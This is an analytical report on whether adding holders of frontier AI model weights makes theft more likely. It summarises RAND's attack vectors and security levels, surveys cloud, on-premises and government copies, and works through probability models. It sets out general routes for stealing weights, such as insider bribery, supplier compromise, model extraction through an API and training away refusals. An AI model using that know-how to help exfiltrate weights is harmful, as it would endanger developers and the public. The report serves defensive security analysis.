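# Does each additional holder of frontier AI model weights make theft more likely?

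## What are model weights, and what does it take to steal them?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers. Training starts with numbers that are close to random. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, compares its predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next predictions. After weeks or months, training ends, and the final numbers are the model's weights. When someone asks the finished model a question, a computer puts the words through a long series of calculations with the weights and produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This is called inference. The model's architecture is the plan for these calculations, meaning how many layers of numbers there are and how they connect.

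The weights are stored on disk as a file, and anyone who can read the whole file can copy it. The copy runs as well as the original. The owner may not notice the theft, because the original stays where it was, and has no practical way to recall the stolen copy.

Some developers keep their weights closed, so customers send questions to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API) and receive answers without getting a copy of the weights. Other developers publish open weights, which anyone may download and run, so there is no secret to steal. A holder is an organisation whose systems store or run a usable copy of the weights, whether or not it trained the model. A cloud company that runs a developer's model on its own machines is therefore a holder, but a business that only buys answers through the API is not. The holders that matter most here are those with closed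 weights for a frontier-class model, meaning one at or near the best capability available at the time.

### What the file is worth

Stealing a model's weights saves a thief nearly all the work of building the model. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, focused its main study of AI theft on weights because they bring together everything expensive about building a model: computing power, training data and improvements in method. It cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run such a model. At that rate, GPT-4's training budget would pay for about 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief without a big developer's efficiency would pay more per token, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's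 trying to steal frontier AI models*, the study's lead author said the true saving was probably larger, since direct training costs leave out talent and infrastructure. These figures date from 2024, and he expected training costs to keep rising.

The thief also escapes supervision. A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can log what customers ask, block some requests and close accounts, but it can't do this with a stolen copy. The copy keeps its trained tendency to refuse certain requests, though Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that whoever has the weights can train that away.

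Banerjee's short and admittedly hasty blog post helps explain why someone might steal model weights. Selling access to a stolen model looks like a poor business, because the developer has more hardware and can undercut the thief. Selling the file itself to another government might bring in $100 million or more, though Banerjee doubts that it would. The stronger motive is to get a model that the developer uses internally and has not yet released. If such a model greatly speeds up AI research, a country that steals it can use it in its own research and close the gap with the leader. Timing matters a great deal for this kind of theft, because the same file could be worth much less a year later.

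### Size, and what a thief still needs

Frontier model weights are large files. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. They contain 2.8 trillion numbers, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. That is a little over half a byte per number, because the weights are stored in a compressed format. At two bytes per number, which is common for uncompressed models, the same weights would take up 5.6 terabytes.

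RAND assumes that the large size of model weights makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Moving Kimi K3's weights would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but two weeks at ten megabits per second. For this reason, one of the stronger protections RAND lists is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about this limit. Some thought it extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought it ineffective and bound to hamper legitimate use. The limit does not protect a copy on another, less restricted machine, and Kimi K3's weights, at 1.56 terabytes, fit on a portable drive.

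A thief who has the file also needs computing power to run it. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. That is too many for a hobbyist but a modest number for a government or a sizeable company. On the day Willison wrote about the release, seven providers were already selling access to Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Those providers had an advantage over a thief, because Moonshot wanted them to succeed and gave them instructions.

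The other requirement is the architecture, which RAND regards as harder to protect than the weights. It is a small enough amount of information for an engineer to memorize, and many employees need to know it to do their jobs. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights. So a developer would be unwise to assume that stolen weights will be useless because the thief lacks the architecture.

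### Attackers and defences

To find out how someone might get hold of the file, RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and searched for attacks that had worked against real systems. It arrived at 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the target's machines
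- abusing credentials that belong to legitimate users
- undermining the system that controls access
- going around the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI systems
- reaching data or networks by unusual routes, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, meaning bribery, extortion, planted employees and the like

These, together with the people, software, hardware, buildings and suppliers they run through, make up the attack surface. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd's view that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Such an attacker will find some flaw if there is enough surface to search. Spending heavily on one category also does not make up for neglecting another, since even excellent software security does not protect against a bribed employee.

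RAND then ranks attacking operations in five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The budgets and headcounts for each class are rough upper limits on a continuous scale.

| Class | People, time and money | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
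| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and much better access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

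Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes, so a system at SL3 can likely stop an OC3 operation. Each level includes the measures of the ones below it. A company can roughly reach SL1 by using modern commercial products sensibly. At SL2, the company follows good practice everywhere, keeps weights off laptops and gathers all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems. SL3 adds protection against the company's own staff and requires two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. At SL5, the weights also stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use.

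The upper half of RAND's scale is informed opinion that has had little testing. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some maintained that the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

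RAND states that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though this figure covers targets of any kind, not just AI weights. States undertake OC5 operations rarely, so if only an OC5 operation could steal a holder's weights, a state would have to consider them worth one of those rare efforts. States can attempt many more thefts from a holder whose security an OC4 operation could defeat.

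The experts also scored how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND warns that each score refers to a single operation, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is higher where many are likely. The scores assume an average technology company with only SL1 protection, and they count an attack as a success if it brings the attacker meaningfully nearer to the weights, even if other steps must follow. They are therefore not probabilities of theft. The public record also calls for caution, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

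### Other people's copies

Most of the 38 vectors would exist even if the developer were the only holder. A few depend on where else the weights are stored and who else can access them.

RAND's entry for "additional (less secure) copies" is mainly about copies inside one organisation, such as a backup, a research team's local version, or a training snapshot that nobody remembered to delete. Its examples come from outside AI. Attackers reached user data at Uber through database backups in a less protected environment, and a thief took a laptop with personal records of 17.5 million American veterans and service members. RAND concludes that weights remain open to theft if a less secure copy exists, however good the security is otherwise. This weakest-link claim is about a single organisation and may not fully apply to a group of separate ones. A copy at a partner company, like a forgotten backup,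 is outside the developer's own protection, but the partner presumably knows the copy exists and has its own security team, which could be better than the developer's.

Attackers can also get in through vendors that have access to information. Those who broke into the US Office of Personnel Management, which handled background checks on government staff, used a credential they had stolen from a subcontractor, and the breach affected tens of millions of records. A vendor can give attackers another way in without storing the weights, so a count of holders will miss some of the outsiders who add risk.

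RAND's category of organisationally approved access covers cases where some or all of an organisation's leaders knowingly let an outsider reach sensitive material, often covertly and for payment. RAND's example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used to monitor internet traffic under court authorisation. A secret arrangement with an intelligence service fits this category better than an outside laboratory openly testing a model. A neighbouring entry covers leverage, such as an investor pressing a company into a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access. The company might never realise that it had been compromised.

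RAND says weights need protection in five settings: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public API and on-premises deployment. The last involves other holders most directly, because a separate organisation runs the model itself. The SL3 measures require the supply chain's security to be as good as the organisation's own. A developer can write this requirement into a contract, but it is harder to check, year after year, that a cloud partner or government department meets it.

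### Copying the behaviour, stealing the ideas

Distillation and model extraction are easy to confuse with the theft of weights. In distillation, a company trains its own model on a closed model's answers to a great many questions, and the new model picks up some of the original's abilities. The new model has different weights, and the company never touches the original file. RAND nevertheless includes distillation among its 38 vectors, along with model extraction, in which an attacker tries to infer the weights themselves from the answers. Researchers have used ordinary customer access to recover one component of several OpenAI models this way. RAND's experts could not agree whether full extraction was very easy or obviously infeasible. Both methods work through a service that the developer offers to customers, so the developer would be exposed even if no one else held the weights.

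A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the theft of research ideas. It defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements in method halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

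Weights are a file that a developer can keep in one place and guard, whereas insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable insights could be passed on in a short, casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for stealing insights, six of which have no counterpart in the earlier study. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight helps the thief build better models, possibly over several generations, if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. To use their example, a rival that learned early how to train models on human feedback would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every model it built afterwards.

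The categories overlap somewhat because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Banerjee expects a thief to learn little beyond the architecture, unless the developer had trained the model on its internal documents. On either view, a cloud company can run a model without knowing how to train one. An additional holder therefore spreads the weights further but may barely spread the insights, so the number of holders matters mainly for the theft of weights.

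This report tests two claims about that theft. The first is that each additional holder gives attackers another way in, so the whole group is only as secure as its least protected member. The second is that dispersion, the spread of frontier-class weights over many holders, makes any one breach less harmful, because a stolen model is worth little to a thief who could get something nearly as good elsewhere.

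## Who holds frontier model weights besides the companies that train them?

Anthropic and OpenAI run much of their work on other companies' machines. As of early October 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX have agreements that involve running one or both developers' models. A US nuclear-weapons laboratory has a copy of an older OpenAI model, and Google lets customers run Gemini on servers in their own buildings. Some of these organisations can probably read the weights, some have a locked file, and some see only the model's answers.

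An organisation has possession when the weights are on its systems in a form its staff could read. A dishonest administrator, or an attacker who took over the administrator's account, could copy a working model. An organisation has custody when the weights are on its machines but encrypted, and only a sealed-off part of the computer can unlock them. Its staff can switch the machine off or carry it away, but in principle they can't get a working copy out of it. An organisation has access when it sends questions and gets answers while the weights stay somewhere else. Organisations with possession or custody are holders, but those with only access are not. Custody should leave a thief much less to work with than possession.

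Contracts and press releases tend not to distinguish clearly between these conditions. A company may have a legal right to another company's weights without having taken a copy. A company may also own the machines while someone else operates the model on them. If a developer rents machines and runs its own software on them, the owner's staff may never need to access the weights. But whoever controls a computer can usually read its memory, unless special hardware prevents it.

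### The developers and everyone else

The number of frontier developers depends on the definition of "frontier". RAND counts a model as frontier if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. Taken literally, that might leave only one or two developers in a given month. A looser definition counts every developer whose closed, general-purpose models are among the largest and most capable. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) use a similar test in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study of how states depend on foreign AI, and name four model families: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, which has belonged to SpaceX since it bought Elon Musk's laboratory xAI.

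That makes four developers as of August 2026, though the list may not be complete. Meta would be the obvious fifth under a slightly lower bar, since its announcements suggest that its best models can carry out cyberattacks unsupervised. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights are open in any case, falls short on at least one direct comparison. When British and American government testers ran it against a simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

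Outside the four developers' own data centres, the documented cases are these:

| Organisation | Whose model | Latest date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic's, OpenAI's | April 2026 | Copies in accounts that Amazon owns; unclear whether its staff can read the weights |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's, Anthropic's | June 2026 | Licence to OpenAI's weights; hosts Claude, which Anthropic operates; readability unclear |
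| Google's cloud | OpenAI's | Mid-2025 | Agreement to run OpenAI's services; condition unclear |
| SpaceX | Anthropic's | May 2026 | Hosts Claude; readability unclear |
| Customers running Gemini on their premises | Google's | July 2026 | Custody in the internet-connected version; less clear in the isolated version |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | OpenAI's o3 | August 2025 | Copy on a classified system; readability unclear |
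| Government testers in the UK and US | Several developers' | July 2026 | Access; no sign of a copy |

### Clouds that run other companies' models

Amazon has described its arrangement in the most detail. Its cloud business, AWS, sells several developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers a model to AWS. The Bedrock team then makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software for running and training the model, and puts it in accounts that the team owns and operates. The team has one such account for each developer in every region (a cluster of data centres in one part of the world) where Bedrock is available. Amazon might not offer every model in every region.

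The developer can't get into any of these accounts, so it never sees the questions Amazon's customers ask. This protects the customers, but it also means that the developer must rely on Amazon to notice if someone copies the weights. AWS does not say whether its own engineers can read them. It is safer to assume that Amazon does hold the weights, because AWS doesn't mention any encryption in its description that would lock its engineers out.

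Amazon also sells Claude through the Claude Platform on AWS. AWS says that it operates Bedrock entirely itself, whereas Anthropic operates the Claude Platform and processes customers' data outside AWS's security boundary. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* draws the same distinction. A customer may pay Amazon for either service, so an Amazon bill does not show that Amazon's staff have the weights. The boundary around customers' data also does not establish whose machines run the model.

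Amazon added OpenAI's models to Bedrock in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) reports that Amazon announced the offering one day after Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to resell the models. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 was available immediately as a limited preview and that GPT-5.5 would follow within weeks. If Amazon applies its usual rules, OpenAI now has deployment accounts alongside Anthropic's, and the same team runs both.

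Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and has the machines to run them. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030 at the latest. Model weights, architecture and the code for running models generally don't count as research, and Microsoft keeps its rights to them.

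It is unclear whether Microsoft has rights to models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI classes these models as research, which on a plain reading would give Microsoft rights to them until 2030. Fortune (2025) reported the opposite, that Microsoft would have rights to the weights of production models but no access to those of research models. Lockwood, who published a summary of the terms, also found them unclear. The question matters because an unreleased model is the one that a rival state would most want to steal.

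Under an amended agreement that Microsoft announced in April 2026, its licence from OpenAI still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud. OpenAI's products will still normally ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so new OpenAI models should reach Microsoft's machines early. Running a model on Azure requires a working copy there, though the licence does not prove that Microsoft keeps a separate copy of its own.

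Customers of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, can choose a version of Claude hosted on Azure or one hosted on Anthropic's infrastructure (Anthropic, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*). The first models on offer were Claude Opus 4.8 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported in June that Azure's machines do the inference in the Azure version, so the weights must be present on them. Microsoft owns these machines, which it says are Nvidia Blackwell Ultra systems, but Anthropic operates the inference. Anthropic does not say whether Microsoft's administrators could read the weights.

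Google both develops its own models and hosts other companies' models. OpenAI agreed in the summer of 2025 to use Google's cloud to run its services, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), from an analyst firm that follows Microsoft. Google has also sold access to Claude through its cloud since 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s models are now available everywhere* reports that OpenAI has committed to buy capacity from Oracle, but that commitment does not show which models, if any, already run there.

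SpaceX is an unusual case because it hosts a direct competitor. In May 2026 it agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis that xAI had built for itself. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reported that Anthropic would use its more than 220,000 Nvidia chips to answer questions from Claude's paying subscribers. This requires working copies of Claude in the data centre, probably a great many.

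According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), xAI would use only a separate supercomputer, Colossus 2. But SpaceX's filing for its share offering, quoted in Willison (2026), describes a deal that gives Anthropic capacity at both sites for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Grok and Claude may therefore run at the same SpaceX site. The quoted terms do not cover who administers the machines or whether SpaceX's staff could read what is on them.

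Amazon and Microsoft now host both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and SpaceX hosts its own and Anthropic's. Google very likely also hosts more than one frontier developer's models, since it has Gemini and an agreement with OpenAI. A single break-in at a company like this could expose two developers' weights at once, which affects the odds of theft.

Some of the machines that hold the weights are outside the United States. Tech Wire Asia reported that customers of Claude on Azure can choose between a US zone and a global one, and Amazon's regions span several continents. These facts don't show which countries have a copy of a particular model. The global zone presumably includes foreign data centres, but a customer's choice of zone determines where Azure may process a request. The weights could already be in places that customer never uses.

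### Copies on customers' premises

Gemini is the clearest example of a closed model that customers can run in their own buildings. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called it the first proprietary frontier model available this way, at a time in 2025 when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered its latest models on premises. Customers run it on Google Distributed Cloud, which puts Google's cloud software on machines outside Google's data centres. Google sells the system in sizes from a single server to hundreds of racks, either connected to the internet or air-gapped (cut off from outside networks).

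Google's general release of Gemini for on-premises data centers in August 2025 included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (SiliconANGLE, 2025). SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists early customers including three Singapore government bodies, the Japanese telecoms company KDDI and a firm called Liquid C2. Cloud companies can also act as intermediaries. Cirrascale, a smaller one, advertises private Gemini installations, both connected and air-gapped.

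Google Cloud describes how it keeps control of the model in the connected version. The customer buys a specific Dell server with eight Nvidia accelerators, and a Google technician installs the software. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, whose memory the rest of the computer should not be able to read. The server must also regularly send Google evidence over the internet that it is running the approved software unaltered, a procedure called remote attestation. If this contact fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down until it is restored.

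Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* presents this as a way to protect the weights while the model is running. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer looks after the hardware, and Google supplies and manages the software. So, according to Google, the customer has custody and can unplug the server, but should not be able to read the model.

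An air-gapped server can't check in with Google over the internet, so that control is unavailable. SiliconANGLE reported that Google Distributed Cloud can keep data encrypted during processing on both ordinary processors and AI accelerators, which may protect the weights too. But a customer that owns an isolated machine, or an intelligence service working with that customer, could examine it indefinitely without Google noticing, so the security of the weights would depend on how well the hardware encryption resists attack.

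The models on these servers are also getting old. Google lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash for the connected version, and by October 2026 neither 2.5 Flash nor 2.5 Pro is frontier-class. A thief could still learn something from them, but would not get Google's best model.

### Governments and testers

The best-documented government copy is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which helps maintain the US nuclear arsenal. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network. Los Alamos shares the machine with the other two nuclear-weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

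An OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights, according to a passage van der Weij quotes from Keating's Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). The file itself clearly left OpenAI. It is less certain whether laboratory staff can read it, and neither the laboratory nor OpenAI says in its announcement that they can. OpenAI can hardly supervise a machine on a classified network as Google supervises a connected server, so it must depend largely on the laboratory's own controls, which could well be better than OpenAI's. The model was OpenAI's latest reasoning model when the laboratory announced it, but it is now well behind the frontier.

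Other agencies buy access to models instead of holding the weights. Under its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI can provide its API to US national security customers on any cloud. But a cloud company that serves these agencies from separate data centres needs another copy of the weights there.

Outside testers probably add fewer copies of the weights than their work might suggest. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models before release, under voluntary arrangements with developers. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models whose system-level safeguards were off. A developer can switch off those safeguards on its own servers, so the testers did not need the weights. The Kimi K3 assessment came out on 23 July 2026, four days before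 Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, which suggests that the tests of Kimi K3 also ran through Moonshot's service. Someone who stole a tester's login might be able to question an unreleased model with few restrictions, but could not copy its weights that way.

Six organisations hold recent frontier-class models: the four developers, Amazon and Microsoft. This assumes that the two clouds have kept up with new releases since the spring. Google and SpaceX appear twice in the census, but this count is of organisations rather than contracts, and both are already among the four developers. The number of physical sites and separate copies is certainly much larger, and no developer publishes a full list of either.

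### What one new holder adds

When a developer that has run its model only in its own data centres places a copy with a foreign cloud company, it adds that company's engineers, who install software, replace failed parts and respond to alarms. The number who could reach the weights depends on who operates the model. On Bedrock, an attacker could also bribe, threaten or impersonate members of Amazon's service team. When Anthropic operates the inference on Azure, the additional people are mainly those who maintain the hardware and the underlying cloud. The model's users add little to this risk. OpenAI put the number of scientists at the US national laboratories at about 15,000, but a scientist who types questions into a model on Venado has no direct way to copy it.

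The new holder's building needs guards, locks and rules about who may carry equipment in and out. Colossus 1 is a single very large site, so its guards have one perimeter to watch. Gemini can run on one server in a customer's machine room, where the people with keys may include contractors who don't know what model weights are. Custody makes a stolen server less useful to a thief, but the developer still has valuable weights in a room it does not control.

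The weights also have to reach the new site, usually more than once, because each new version must be delivered too. OpenAI could send a person with briefcases to one laboratory. A developer that supplies many cloud regions would more plausibly send the file over a network, which requires credentials and software at both ends that an attacker could abuse. Someone must then update and monitor the running model. An attacker could target a remote connection used for this work, but isolating the site makes it harder for the developer to see what is happening there.

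Each site has its own set of suppliers. Google's approved server alone has a Dell chassis and remote-management controller, Intel processors, Nvidia accelerators, and network adapters from Mellanox and Broadcom. Los Alamos's supercomputer is an HPE machine with Nvidia chips. The lists overlap considerably because nearly everyone buys from Nvidia. An additional holder therefore adds fewer new suppliers than a simple count would suggest, but a flaw in a shared supplier's product could affect several holders at once.

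The cloud company's legal jurisdiction can matter more than any of these. A government can order companies on its territory to cooperate, search their buildings and forbid them to tell anyone. An intelligence service with such powers might not need to hack the cloud company. RAND's category of organisationally approved access includes such secret cooperation. The developer's contract offers little protection, because the cloud company can't promise to disobey its own country's law.

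This problem is most direct when the customer is part of a government. One of Google's early customers in Singapore, the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, belongs to the Ministry of Defence. Nothing in the reports suggests that it has tried to extract Gemini's weights, and custody exists partly so that Google doesn't have to rely on a customer's good intentions. But a defence agency would have far more skill and legal protection for such an attempt than an ordinary business.

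Removing a holder also takes work. If Anthropic or SpaceX ended their agreement, Anthropic would have to make sure that no usable copies remained on the machines that SpaceX, a competitor, was about to take back. With 90 days' notice, it would have time to do this properly, but any copy it missed could still be stolen long after the contract ended.

### Why the number is growing, and what limits it

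Customers would rather buy AI from the cloud company they already use for data storage and other services than set up a separate arrangement with another. Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, told Bloomberg that his customers had been asking for OpenAI's models for a very long time. A developer that refuses to supply one of the big clouds therefore loses sales to rivals that will. Anthropic says it wants eventually to close the remaining gaps in models and features between the Azure version of Claude and the version it hosts itself.

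Developers are also short of computing capacity. Axios quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for tenfold growth. Anthropic could hardly build data centres fast enough to meet that demand, which helps explain why it rented one from a competitor. OpenAI contracted in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

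National security work adds copies because laboratories can't send classified data to a public service, so the model has to be installed where the data is kept. Los Alamos National Laboratory planned its Venado supercomputer from the start as a shared classified resource for three laboratories, which requires fewer copies than giving each laboratory its own. Other countries' defence ministries would have the same need, but would probably not want to use an American government computer.

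Foreign governments also worry that the United States could cut off their access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the US. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost the service without warning or any right to compensation under their contracts.

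Most countries could not train a comparable model themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that leading-edge costs grow by a factor of between two and three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on infrastructure they control, and keep open-weight models in reserve. Access guarantees and open-weight models need not add a holder of closed weights, but running a closed model on national infrastructure puts another copy of its weights in another jurisdiction.

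Here the interests of the developer and the foreign government conflict. Google's 30-minute shutdown lets Google stop serving a machine that someone has tampered with, but for a government that fears a sudden American export ban, it creates the dependence the government wanted to escape. An air-gapped copy would be more reliable for the government but harder for Google to protect. A state that insists on a frontier model nobody else can switch off is asking for something close to possession, and developers have good reason to refuse or to offer an older model instead.

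Restricted releases work against this growth, but they do not always reduce the number of holders. When Anthropic disabled its two models in June, customers lost access immediately, but any cloud company that already had the weights could have kept the file. A restriction reduces the number of copies only if the developer withholds the model from some hosts or makes them delete it. Anthropic does withhold some models, at least for a time, and advises Foundry customers to use Anthropic's own infrastructure when they need a model that is not yet available on Azure.

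The strongest models generally have the fewest holders. Delaney and Acharya point out that developers keep new models internal for months before release, and have a growing incentive to keep the best ones for their own research. Counting the public cloud services that offer a developer's models therefore overstates how many organisations have its best one. But the developer may not be the only holder. OpenAI plans to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own AI chips, and Directions on Microsoft does not specify the workloads. If they include training, an unreleased model could be on Amazon's machines months before any customer can use it.

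## Does every additional holder raise the chance of theft?

The usual argument against adding holders combines two claims that can give different answers. The first is that each new holder gives attackers another way in, and the second is that the group is only as secure as its least protected member. If a fifth holder joins four others and protects its copy exactly as well as they do, theft becomes more likely under the first claim but not under the second, because the least protected member is no weaker than before.

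The two statements depend on different assumptions about how attackers behave. Simple probability shows what follows from each. The percentages and costs in the worked examples are illustrations, not estimates for any real holder.

### If each holder is a separate gamble

Assume that an attacker tries to rob every holder in the course of a year, and that success or failure at one holder has no bearing on the others. Call the chance that the first holder loses its weights p1, the second p2, and so on up to pn. The first holder escapes with a chance of 1 − p1. To get the chance that all of them escape, multiply these figures together. The chance P of at least one theft is whatever remains:

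P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)

The expected number of thefts, meaning the average over many imaginary repetitions of the year, is just the sum of the separate chances.

| Holders (illustrative) | Chance of at least one theft | Expected number of thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 5% each | 18.5% | 0.20 |
| Five at 5% each | 22.6% | 0.25 |
| Four at 5%, one at 30% | 43.0% | 0.50 |
| Four at 60% each | 97.4% | 2.40 |
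| Five at 60% each | 99.0% | 3.00 |

On these assumptions, the weakest-link claim is too optimistic. Five holders with a 5% risk each have a combined risk of 22.6%, so the group is much less secure than its least protected member. Improving protection at a strong holder also helps. With four holders at 5% and one at 30%, cutting one strong holder's risk from 5% to 1% lowers the total from 43.0% to 40.6%. Cutting the weak holder's risk to 5% instead lowers the total much further, to 22.6%.

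Each new holder raises the chance of at least one theft by its own chance of theft multiplied by the chance that all the other holders avoid theft. If four holders each have a 5% chance of theft, all four avoid it 81.5% of the time, so a fifth holder with a 30% chance adds about 24 percentage points and one with a 5% chance adds about four. If the four each have a 60% chance, they all avoid theft only 2.6% of the time, so even a fifth holder that was certain to lose its weights could add no more than 2.6 points. When all five holders are equally protected, the fifth adds the most if each has a 20% chance of theft, raising the total from 59.0% to 67.2%.

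The answer depends partly on the attacker. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team argues that the companies can't yet withstand motivated, top state actors. RAND's 2024 judgement that nobody could yet build an SL5 system supports this. If a leading state were willing to spend one of its rare OC5 operations on each holder, the risk might be close to the 60% rows, and a fifth holder would hardly affect whether that state got a model. For a criminal group or a less capable state, the risk might be closer to the 5% rows, where the fifth holder matters more. In both cases the fifth holder raises the expected number of thefts, which is a reason to care about it even when at least one theft is close to certain.

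The same arithmetic applies inside a single holder. *Core Collapse* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes an organisation as a set of paths to something valuable, each with several layers of defence. An attacker has to get through every layer on a path, but needs only one path. If each layer has a 10% chance of failing, the attacker has a 0.1% chance of getting through a path with three layers. With a hundred such paths, the chance of getting through at least one is 9.5%. These numbers are also illustrative, and the Alliance doubts that anyone could measure the real ones.

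The number of holders is therefore only a rough proxy for the number of paths. Two organisations with a hundred paths each are together as exposed as one with two hundred, if the paths are equally hard. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* similarly argues that merging the West's most advanced AI projects would leave fewer systems but not necessarily fewer security components. When Anthropic rents SpaceX's data centre, some of the additional risk would have existed even if Anthropic had built its own, since more machines need more technicians, spare parts and doors.

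### If the attacker robs the cheapest holder

An attacker that compares the holders and needs only one model will rob whichever is cheapest to rob. Suppose that robbing four holders would cost $10 million, $12 million, $15 million and $20 million. The attacker can then get a model for $10 million. Adding a fifth holder that would cost $14 million to rob does not change that, but adding one that would cost $3 million puts a model within reach of every attacker with between $3 million and $10 million to spend. A new holder therefore matters only if it is cheaper to rob than all the others. For the same reason, raising the cost of robbing the $20 million holder to $40 million does not make a model any harder to get.

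Securing the holder that is cheapest to steal from raises the attacker's cost only to that of the next cheapest. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes a similar shift in payment card fraud. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals used cloned cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud without the physical card rose much more than the banks had forecast. Similarly, if the $3 million holder improved its defences until a theft cost $30 million, the attacker would return to the $10 million holder.

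In practice nobody knows these costs precisely, least of all for a holder that has not joined yet. Suppose the cost of robbing each holder is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the holders' costs are unrelated. The chance that one holder costs more than some value x is 1 − x, so the chance that all n do is (1 − x)ⁿ. Adding this up over all values of x from 0 to 1 gives the expected cost of robbing the cheapest holder, which is 1/(n + 1). It is 0.5 for one holder, 0.2 for four and about 0.17 for five. On average, then, each additional holder lowers the cost even for an attacker that robs only the cheapest one. The reduction shrinks as the group grows, and going from nine holders to ten lowers the expected cost only from 0.1 to about 0.09.

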